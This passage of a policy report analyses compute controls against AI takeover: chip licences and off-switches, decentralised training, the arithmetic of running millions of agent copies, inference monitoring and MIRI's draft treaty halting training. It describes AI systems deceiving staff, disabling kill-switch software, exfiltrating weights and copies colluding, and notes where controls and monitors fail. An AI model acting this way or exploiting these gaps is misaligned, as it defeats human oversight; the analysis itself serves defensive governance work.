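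Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. Cankaya notes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying and failing to build electronics that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. They also suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices. Random tests at that rate would have a 63% chance of catching at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them, and would almost certainly catch one if there were 10,000.

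### Halting one cluster or thousands

In a concentrated takeover, licences would be most useful while the AI system still depended on its developer's clusters. Developers can stop a system faster than licences can. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and staff must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But a dangerous system might deceive those staff or disable their software, and a company might hesitate to stop its most valuable project. Licences would let outsiders stop the chips without the developer's help.

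The outsiders would have to notice the danger and act before the system moved its weights to chips without controls. Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising a single device might be enough to extract a model. Petrie's off-switch is designed to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it would not stop such a leak. Encrypting the weights would offer some protection, which is a good reason to combine the two designs.

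These are also the only controls considered so far that could halt a sudden distributed takeover across many owners' hardware. The authority could stop signing new licences, and small and large clusters would stop working as their existing ones ran out. It would not have to work out which company ran which agents, or ask dozens of cloud providers to act together.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that, as a safeguard against abuse, chips could always allow small clusters and certain approved models to run without a licence. This would protect universities and ordinary businesses from a hostile key holder. But it would also weaken the off-switch, because agents could keep running on many small clusters, which might be enough for a distributed takeover.

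In a gradual takeover, people might depend too heavily on the licensed chips to shut them all down by the time they wanted to reverse it, so rationing would be more practical. The authority could cap the total allowance it issued and tighten the cap slowly, which would slow the spread of AI agents without requiring anyone to decide which jobs they may do. If the cap applied to everyone, cautious companies would no longer fall behind competitors that wanted to use more AI. But it would have to cover nearly all countries, or the work would move to chips outside the system.

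The hardware would probably have little effect on the number of capable developers, since it adds so little to the size of a chip. The rules for issuing licences could matter a great deal. Giving every developer the same allowance would make it harder for the richest one to get far ahead, while requiring a long record of safe operation would favour established companies. A new chip designer might also wait years for approval of its security blocks. Allowing small clusters to run without a licence would let hobbyists and universities keep working, but it would not help a new company that needed 100,000 chips to compete with the leaders.

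## Training across scattered computers and running many copies

Most controls on compute work best on large clusters that governments can find and count. Researchers have begun to train models on computers in many places at once, which might make such clusters less important. A model's owner can also run copies of it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The copies are the more urgent problem because companies already run them on an enormous scale, while scattered training is still tiny compared with frontier training.

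### Training with less communication

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of data. Each group produces slightly different corrections to the weights, so the groups average their corrections before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips have to update each other several times a second. Special cables inside a data centre can carry that traffic, but a home internet connection is too slow. For a model with 671 billion parameters, one exchange over a typical home connection would take about eight days, and a full training run would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

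DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. All sites start from the same weights, *θ*. Each one trains alone for a set number of steps and then reports how far its weights have moved. If *m* sites take part and end with weights *θ*₁ to *θ*ₘ, the average movement is

Δ = [(*θ* − *θ*₁) + (*θ* − *θ*₂) + … + (*θ* − *θ*ₘ)] ÷ *m*.

Subtracting Δ from *θ* gives the new shared weights. If one weight starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52, Δ is −0.04 and the new value is 0.54. DiLoCo also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which works better than plain averaging. The sites can work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. They can reduce traffic further by rounding the changes and sending only the largest ones.

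However, when sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, which wastes more compute as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Slow sites and network delays also make it harder to keep a very long run stable, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026).

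One company can use these methods to link its own data centres, or many contributors can use them to pool their chips without a central coordinator. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls only the second case "decentralised", because the two cases raise different problems for governments.

Large developers already train across several sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. In April 2026 Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training. The method also loses less time to hardware failures. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, ordinary training spent 40% of the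 time on useful work, while training in 16 separate groups spent 86% (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026).

Spreading training across several sites would not make a frontier project hard to see. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average, over thirty times as much as a cluster of 20,000 H100s.

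### What contributors have trained over the internet

The largest decentralised run so far produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable chips could help train. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report that each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s, and trained alone for 30 steps between exchanges of updates. Strangers might send useless or harmful updates, so a program checked whether a sample of the updates reduced the model's errors and used the results to select which contributors' work to include and reward.

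Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, reports that the run had about 20 contributors with 160 chips, whereas a frontier model uses tens to hundreds of thousands. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) counts more than 70 contributors, perhaps because people could join and leave.

Here is how Covenant-72B compares with two earlier decentralised runs and with Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists. The figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the 6*ND* formula.

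| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved contributors' chips |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | About 160 B200s |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10^26 | xAI's own cluster |

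Covenant-72B was also the first of these models to perform respectably. It scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 66%. INTELLECT-1 scored 33%, and the version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24%. Nous Research, which develops Consilience, has since announced a move from "provability to performance" in *The Next Phase of Psyche*.

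In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* put the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. That matches the ratio of Covenant-72B's training compute to that of Grok 4, which came out in 2025. Leading developers have probably trained larger models since.

A single donation can provide more compute than all of these contributors combined. Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens in August 2026, using chips donated by a foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife. Based on the figures in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the run needs about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B needed.

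### Whether decentralised training could catch up

The compute used in the largest decentralised training runs grew about twentyfold a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. But it doubts that decentralised growth can last that long, because contributors would have to assemble a vast number of chips.

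Two earlier projects suggest how far decentralised training might get. Folding@home, the largest project of its kind, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but payments for training AI, such as the rewards in the Covenant run, have not yet attracted nearly as much equipment. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

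Results since then support the doubts. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience 40B, far short of twentyfold growth. The Covenant team also had to extend its schedule partway through because participation had fallen. The network behind it then went through a governance crisis and announced plans for a model with a trillion parameters. By August, a successor project on the network had produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 10 billion parameters.

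Home computers are unlikely to make up the shortfall in computing power, because nobody could organise enough of them without being noticed. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

Scattered computers are better suited to the later stages of training, because they can generate practice answers separately and exchange very little data. In 2025, the INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 groups of chips in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. As developers spend more on these stages, a larger share of training will suit scattered hardware.

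Decentralised training also doesn't need to reach the frontier to matter. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a strong Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only about twelve times as much as Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues suggest that if companies stopped releasing their weights, decentralised projects might eventually fill part of the gap.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued in 2024 that decentralized training could undermine laws based on training compute. So far, such training has not undermined thresholds set at 10^26 FLOP. A rule covering every model above 10^23 FLOP would already be hard to enforce through data centres alone, and a network the size of Folding@home could, in principle, train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

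Decentralised training changes the risk of one dominant system very little. Large developers can adopt any improvement in the methods and apply it to far more chips, so it may mainly help them get around electricity shortages. But networks of contributors' computers are a problem if someone needs to stop a dangerous run. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the remaining computers would continue after some dropped out, and no single company could end the run. Kryś and colleagues found that no training network was fully peer-to-peer in 2025, though some developers were aiming for that.

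### The arithmetic of copies

At about two operations per active parameter for each token, the 10^26 FLOP that trained a model with 10^12 parameters could also generate

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^13 tokens.

An agent that writes 10 tokens a second, about three times as fast as people talk, produces about 3.2 × 10^8 tokens a year. The compute used for one training run would therefore keep about 160,000 agents writing for a year. If the training took 100 days on 29,000 H100s, the same chips could run 580,000 agents at once, starting the day after it finished.

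The figure of 580,000 agents is an upper limit for a model of this size. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory as it generates text, which often takes longer than the calculations. Moving data between chips also takes time, so a new index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* compares chips by their memory and connections as well as their speed. Agents also have to read, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. If the chips performed a tenth as many useful operations per second as they do in training, the cluster would run 58,000 agents.

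Smaller models further increase the number of copies that can run. A model with 23 billion active parameters, like Marin's, needs about a fortieth as many operations per token. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, the price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year, while the price of a token falls about 98%. Most of the drop in token prices must come from better models and software, so the same limit on chips allows more agents every year.

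### One owner with many copies

At the rates above, one H100 runs between two and twenty agents. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have run 3 to 34 million copies of a model with 10^12 active parameters, if it had used them for nothing else. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, which falls within that range, though writing speed does not measure the quality of the work.

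Unlike a flaw in one human worker, a flaw in one of these copies would probably be shared by all of them, because they have the same weights. If the model had learned to pursue a goal its developer did not intend, there might be no honest copies to report the others. The copies could also exchange messages much faster than their managers could read them. A concentrated takeover by the copies would not require further training, so a rule that applied only to training would no longer restrict them.

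Controls on chips could still help. A government could limit how much compute one developer devotes to internal agents, or require the developer to report how many agents it is running and what they are allowed to do. Inspectors could check the figures because the chips would be in a few large data centres.

The leaders' share of compute is probably still below half, but Epoch AI expects that it may grow much larger within a few years. If it does, the largest coordinated populations will grow faster than the total, and other owners will have fewer chips to respond with.

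### Many owners with a few copies each

A company that wants its own copies needs enough chips to hold the model in memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with 10^12 parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80, so two standard eight-chip servers would be enough. They could run perhaps 30 to 300 agents, and at the assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, each agent would cost between ten cents and a dollar an hour.

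At those prices, a company has an obvious reason to hand work to agents that can do it acceptably well. Sixteen chips are also far too few to attract a regulator's attention. The American rule on remote access, one of the strictest in force, starts at about 760 H100s, enough to run at least 1,500 agents. A distributed takeover could therefore involve thousands of owners who each stayed well below every threshold.

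The number of chips still limits how many agents can run. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could have run between 40 and 400 million agents of this size, but many of those chips were doing other work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. For now, the shortage of chips is probably slowing the transfer of work to AI more than any law is. But the shortage also means that agents are used where they earn the most, and those may be the places where competition leaves the least room for human oversight.

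### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, training controls no longer matter for that model. Nobody can recall the file, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards, but they still need chips to run it. Kryś and colleagues stress that publishing weights does not by itself spread a capability on a large scale, because running many copies requires specialised hardware that most people can't afford and is mostly in data centres.

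Pooling home computers does not yet change this much. In BigScience's *Petals*, each participant loads part of a model and passes intermediate results to the next participant. The system generates up to six tokens a second for Llama 2 70B and four for Falcon 180B. That is fast enough for a chatbot but would be slow for running a large population of agents.

The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones, though the size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general capability at four months since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025. The gap was six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven on a visual test using IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with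 private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Interconnects also finds that open models are less robust in use than their scores suggest, for example on long tasks.

A lag of less than a year gives governments little time to prepare. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest closed models, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In October Epoch AI showed that another open model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

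Training thresholds have not covered some of the strongest open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were each trained with between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU's threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out five months earlier and may have used eleven times as much compute.

It is much harder to measure how widely people use these models. Chatham House has noted that companies are adopting smaller ones for specific tasks, but a company that downloads a model does not have to tell anyone how many copies it runs. A closed model's developer can count the tokens it sells and change the terms of use. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking, and let Anthropic release it again only with extra safeguards.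 No government could do that with a model already downloaded to thousands of computers.

The supply of new open models may not last. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and Astral Codex Ten doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion. Most come from a few Chinese companies, and China's government could stop them, for example by banning new releases, as one proposed agreement between the United States and China would do. But the existing models would remain available, and their owners could keep improving them.

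Open weights make a concentrated takeover somewhat less likely, because rivals and defenders have access to AI that is only months behind the leader's. The benefit is smaller if the leader also has most of the chips, or if AI research speeds up so much that a few months become a decisive lead. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few companies. They seem right that collective ownership could help, but a cheap model that everyone can use may also speed up the replacement of human work, which drives the gradual takeover that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

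### Watching models while they run

If training controls miss so much, governments could try to regulate inference directly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to do this and rates them on the same four-step readiness scale as the earlier study of hardware controls. Some monitor how people use a model. Others verify facts about its use, such as which model produced an answer. Others enforce limits, such as restrictions on what an agent may do while it runs.

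Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that a major company already uses commercially. This rating only means that the basic technology exists, so the fifteen may not be as far ahead of on-chip licences as it suggests. For example, a company may already log requests to catch abusive customers, but a regulator still needs a way to know that the log is complete. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step less ready.

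The controls work best when the company running the model cooperates and its users are not very skilled. Ansari finds none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself and knows how to subvert them. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, though not those on the platform that serves it. An AI system that had taken over its developer's servers would be much like a hostile operator, so these controls are weakest in the later stages of a concentrated takeover. They would be more useful earlier, while honest staff still ran the servers and wanted to know what the agents were doing.

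Providers can count each customer's tokens without reading them, and the totals would show which industries were handing over work to agents and how fast. The totals would not show whether agents from different companies had begun to work together, or whether a person still checked their decisions. To learn that, somebody would have to look at what the agents read and write, including the personal and commercial information of everyone they deal with. Ansari points out that this intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run does, and that the law on it is much less developed than the technology.

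People could not do the reading themselves. Someone who read 20,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year would get through 40 million, so reading the 5 × 10^13 tokens from the earlier example would take 1.25 million people. Reading a random sample of one token in 10,000 would take only 125 people, but the sample could easily miss a short exchange between two agents. AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring, and they might share the flaws of the systems they watched.

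Companies already read some conversations. Astral Codex Ten describes how OpenAI banned a user over violent posts but decided not to tell the police, because the posts did not meet its threshold for an imminent threat. Months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated the case. Companies could not give that much attention to each of millions of agents, most of which do nothing suspicious.

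The biggest gap is in coverage, because Ansari's ratings apply to large commercial providers, and many of the controls become ineffective when people run open-weight models on their own machines. Strict monitoring by the large providers might even encourage some customers to switch to such models. Only controls on the chips themselves could cover those copies, and the licensing hardware that might do so is still years away. A rule requiring every small host of open models to monitor its customers would extend coverage somewhat, but would also favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which can spread the cost over far more users.

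## The MIRI proposal for a global limit on training

Apart from the bill by Sanders and Casar, the measures described so far would let the leading developers keep training larger models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop that training everywhere. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training worldwide until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

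They think this halt might have to last for decades. In their view, developers are not on track to align such a system with human interests, and even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

### The training limits

The draft sorts training runs by the compute they use. The table's last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to supply that compute, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in earlier sections.

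| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 6 months |

The general ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have covered Kimi K2.5 and Marin's run on donated chips, but not Covenant-72B, which used about half the limit. Companies could keep using models they already had, even those trained with far more compute.

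A developer in the middle tier would have to show its code and data to a new Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the limits day to day. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt some projects from the limits, such as medical systems, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

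The limits are low because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the 10^24 FLOP limit as a gamble that this is too little compute to train one with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure those before training.

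### Sixteen chips and better algorithms

Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. In a year they could perform

16 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is a fifth of the amount at which the general ban begins. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times than those in the table, 7.3 days to the reporting level and two years to the ban, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips.

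These times shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years, and 16 H100s could train it in a little over two months. To keep the training time at five years, the coalition would have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters to five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so many home computers would exceed the limit a year or two after that.

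Progress may be much faster than threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the draft, found a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. At 16-fold, the cluster limit would fall to a single chip after one year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

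A commenter on MIRI's post about the limits suggested that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about four hours, and no registry could enforce a limit that low. The training limits can only last if algorithms stop improving, so the draft also restricts research.

### Registering chips and checking their use

The draft gives countries 120 days to register their clusters and gather them in monitored sites. Owners could keep ownership of their chips, and the largest data centres could stay where they are. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to a larger site, where their owners could use them remotely. Under a more realistic timetable in an appendix, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They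 would need two years to find the rest.

Big clusters are easy to find, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a registered site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. The United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

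Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was using the chips at registered sites for forbidden training. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared jobs. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since ordinary training needs much faster connections than inference does. Methods like DiLoCo make this limit less effective. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors, but until then a site that inspectors could not verify would have to switch its chips off.

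Some chips would escape, and one member of the team at MIRI guesses the number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. A secret project would need about four years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that went into Grok 4 if it had 10,000 chips, and a month if it had 500,000. A project with 500,000 chips could hardly hide in one building, so it would probably have to spread them out.

The original draft left a gap because it counted only computing speed. Nvidia's older A100 has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed, so an unregistered site could have held about 50 of them and trained part of a much larger model. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. By its estimate, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model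 and requires five times as many sites. The operation would need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one could report it.

A government could still afford to cheat. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six workshop papers reports a simulation in which less than $4 billion of hardware, divided among sites too small to require registration, was enough to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That makes informants at least as important as the registry. The draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum.

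### Restricting research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on distributed training, better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

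Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that limits on compute would fail without it. Algorithms improve steadily, but a single discovery can also bring a sudden jump in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

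Limiting chips would not stop most of this work. MIRI cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments. Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well. They could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. MIRI's rough guess is that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to a third of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped.

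Critics object that a committee would decide what counts as forbidden research, and that the ban would slow work on making AI safe. MIRI has no full answer to the first objection. In November 2025 it said it did not yet have a good working definition of restricted research. One of the 2026 workshop papers examines more than 20 ways to verify a ban, but does not recommend what to ban. MIRI replies to the second objection that the ban can be fairly narrow, and that the alternative is to let a dangerous capability become cheap enough for anyone to build.

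In the United States, the ban might violate the right to free speech. Scher and colleagues compare it to a 1946 law that treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even at a private company. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates the right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided the question.

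Better training data may be even harder to control than research. Epoch AI suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. The draft covers methods of producing data, but the strongest existing models would stay in use, and people could ask them to write training material for new ones. In a normal business, these requests might look much like any other request for text.

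### Violations and countries outside the agreement

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If that did not settle the matter, the coalition could require extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could sabotage it with a cyberattack or destroy its chips by force. The attack would have to be proportionate and avoid civilian harm where practical, and could not serve as a pretext for seizing territory. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

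Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the reported US–Israeli cyberattack that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010 and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases, strong countries attacked a weaker one. It is much harder to imagine the United States bombing a Chinese data centre, or China accepting the attack because a treaty said it should. Between the two founders, the threat of attack would probably deter cheating more through fear of what might follow than through a planned response.

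The same powers would apply to countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues take seriously the objection that cautious countries would stop while reckless ones overtook them. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

MIRI replies that countries outside the coalition would have trouble getting enough chips. Members would refuse to sell to them, could ban imports of their AI services, and would forbid their own citizens from helping with banned research abroad. Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised chips. One reader asked what would stop a rich drug cartel from hiring researchers and buying up chips. MIRI answered that governments would treat this much like other attempts to obtain weapons of mass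 destruction, and that few people know how to build frontier AI.

This is a good answer for the first few years, provided China takes part. China's growing chip industry helps it get around American export controls, but the MIRI agreement would subject Chinese factories to the same inspections as everyone else's. The answer gets weaker as algorithms improve, because outsiders could continue research that members had banned, and each advance would reduce the number of chips they needed.

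### Stopping new models while existing ones keep running

If the halt worked, it would prevent both a single dominant superintelligence and several competing ones, which no other measure considered so far does. Unlike export controls, it would hold back the leading developer as well as its rivals, so nobody's lead would grow.

But the draft assumes that the models already in use cannot do much of the work of improving AI. Scher and colleagues thought this was reasonable in August 2025, but a year later AI was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development largely on its own. They say that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. Judging by Anthropic's experience, a halt that began now would need controls on inference from the start.

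Otherwise, the hidden chips would be more dangerous than their training capacity suggests. At 2 to 20 agents per H100, 500,000 hidden chips could run between 1 million and 10 million copies of an existing model. A secret project could use some of these copies to develop better algorithms and the remaining chips to run experiments. Inspectors could not interview these AI researchers or check where they worked.

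A gradual distributed takeover could also continue, because the chips already sold would still run agents and factories would keep making more chips. The limit on further training would let a company train an existing model with 10^12 active parameters on about 17 billion more tokens, enough to adapt it to many jobs. Firms that kept people in charge would face the same competition from firms that did not.

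Scher and colleagues say a halt would help to prevent mass unemployment. It probably would, since companies could not replace today's models with much better ones. But MIRI set the limits mainly to prevent superintelligence, and notes that someone worried about jobs might choose different limits. The one tool in the draft that could slow job losses is a cap that the founding states could set on the number of AI chips made each year. However, the cap's stated purpose is to stop countries from stockpiling chips, and it allows for modest growth.

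Under the halt, no company could legally build a more advanced general-purpose model. Smaller developers could still train models below 10^24 FLOP, but they would need permission from two governments for anything above 10^22 FLOP.

### The power of the founding states

An Executive Council would control the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, which could admit others. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and amend the treaty. South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential memory chips and lithography machines, would have no vote unless the founders gave them one.

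The draft has several safeguards against misuse. The council can act only if all its members agree, and any member can veto a decision of the technical body. The council can dismiss the head of that body, who serves a four-year term and can serve a second. In an emergency the head can change the training limits, the cluster size or the research rules immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Inspectors may not take data from a training site, and no country has to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year. A conference open to all members reviews the agreement every three years.

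Most of these rules protect the founders from each other. Other members can suggest amendments, but the council can ignore their suggestions and adopt its own amendments without those members' consent. A member that objects can leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable all its registered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

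The founders' vetoes also weaken enforcement. A surprise inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and giving them everything the technical body learns. But if the evidence pointed to a violation by one founder, the other would have to choose between accepting it and acting alone.

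Gathering chips in known places makes them easier to inspect but also easier for the host government to seize. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the site could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and match the compute used for Grok 4 in less than five months, and using several sites together would be faster. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the benefits of existing AI were worth having less warning. They suggest that the founders could reduce the danger by installing switches that let each disable the other's clusters, or by keeping important clusters in third countries.

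### How the halt would end

Some critics of the proposal agree that governments need to control the race but say the draft has no exit plan. They favour a rival plan that would let developers build more capable AI gradually, under supervision. They argue that safety researchers need strong models to study and could use AI systems that people can still control to speed up their work. They also doubt that a halt would last 30 years, because such agreements often broke down in their simulations. If a long halt collapsed after little progress on safety, the race would resume and much of the time would have been wasted.

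Scher and colleagues describe conditions under which the halt might end, including a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single development project monitored by the whole world. They add that leaders might want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first. They say a short pause might be enough, but that governments should prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

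Scher and colleagues are sceptical about having AI do the safety research. Early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to believe that these systems shared human goals, or that the systems could safely do useful work even if they did not. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely, and call relying on them an irresponsible gamble.

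The critics are right that the draft has far more detail on starting the halt than on ending it. It does not specify how much evidence would be enough, and either founder could block higher limits. Defenders reply that the council could approve larger training runs once researchers had made a convincing case for their safety, and that people with more knowledge should decide the details. If the council approved them step by step, the two plans would have much in common. The remaining disagreement is whether to train stronger models before anyone has solved alignment, which depends mostly on whether people could control those models while using them to help solve it.

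## Plan A: a shared compute ceiling with many developers

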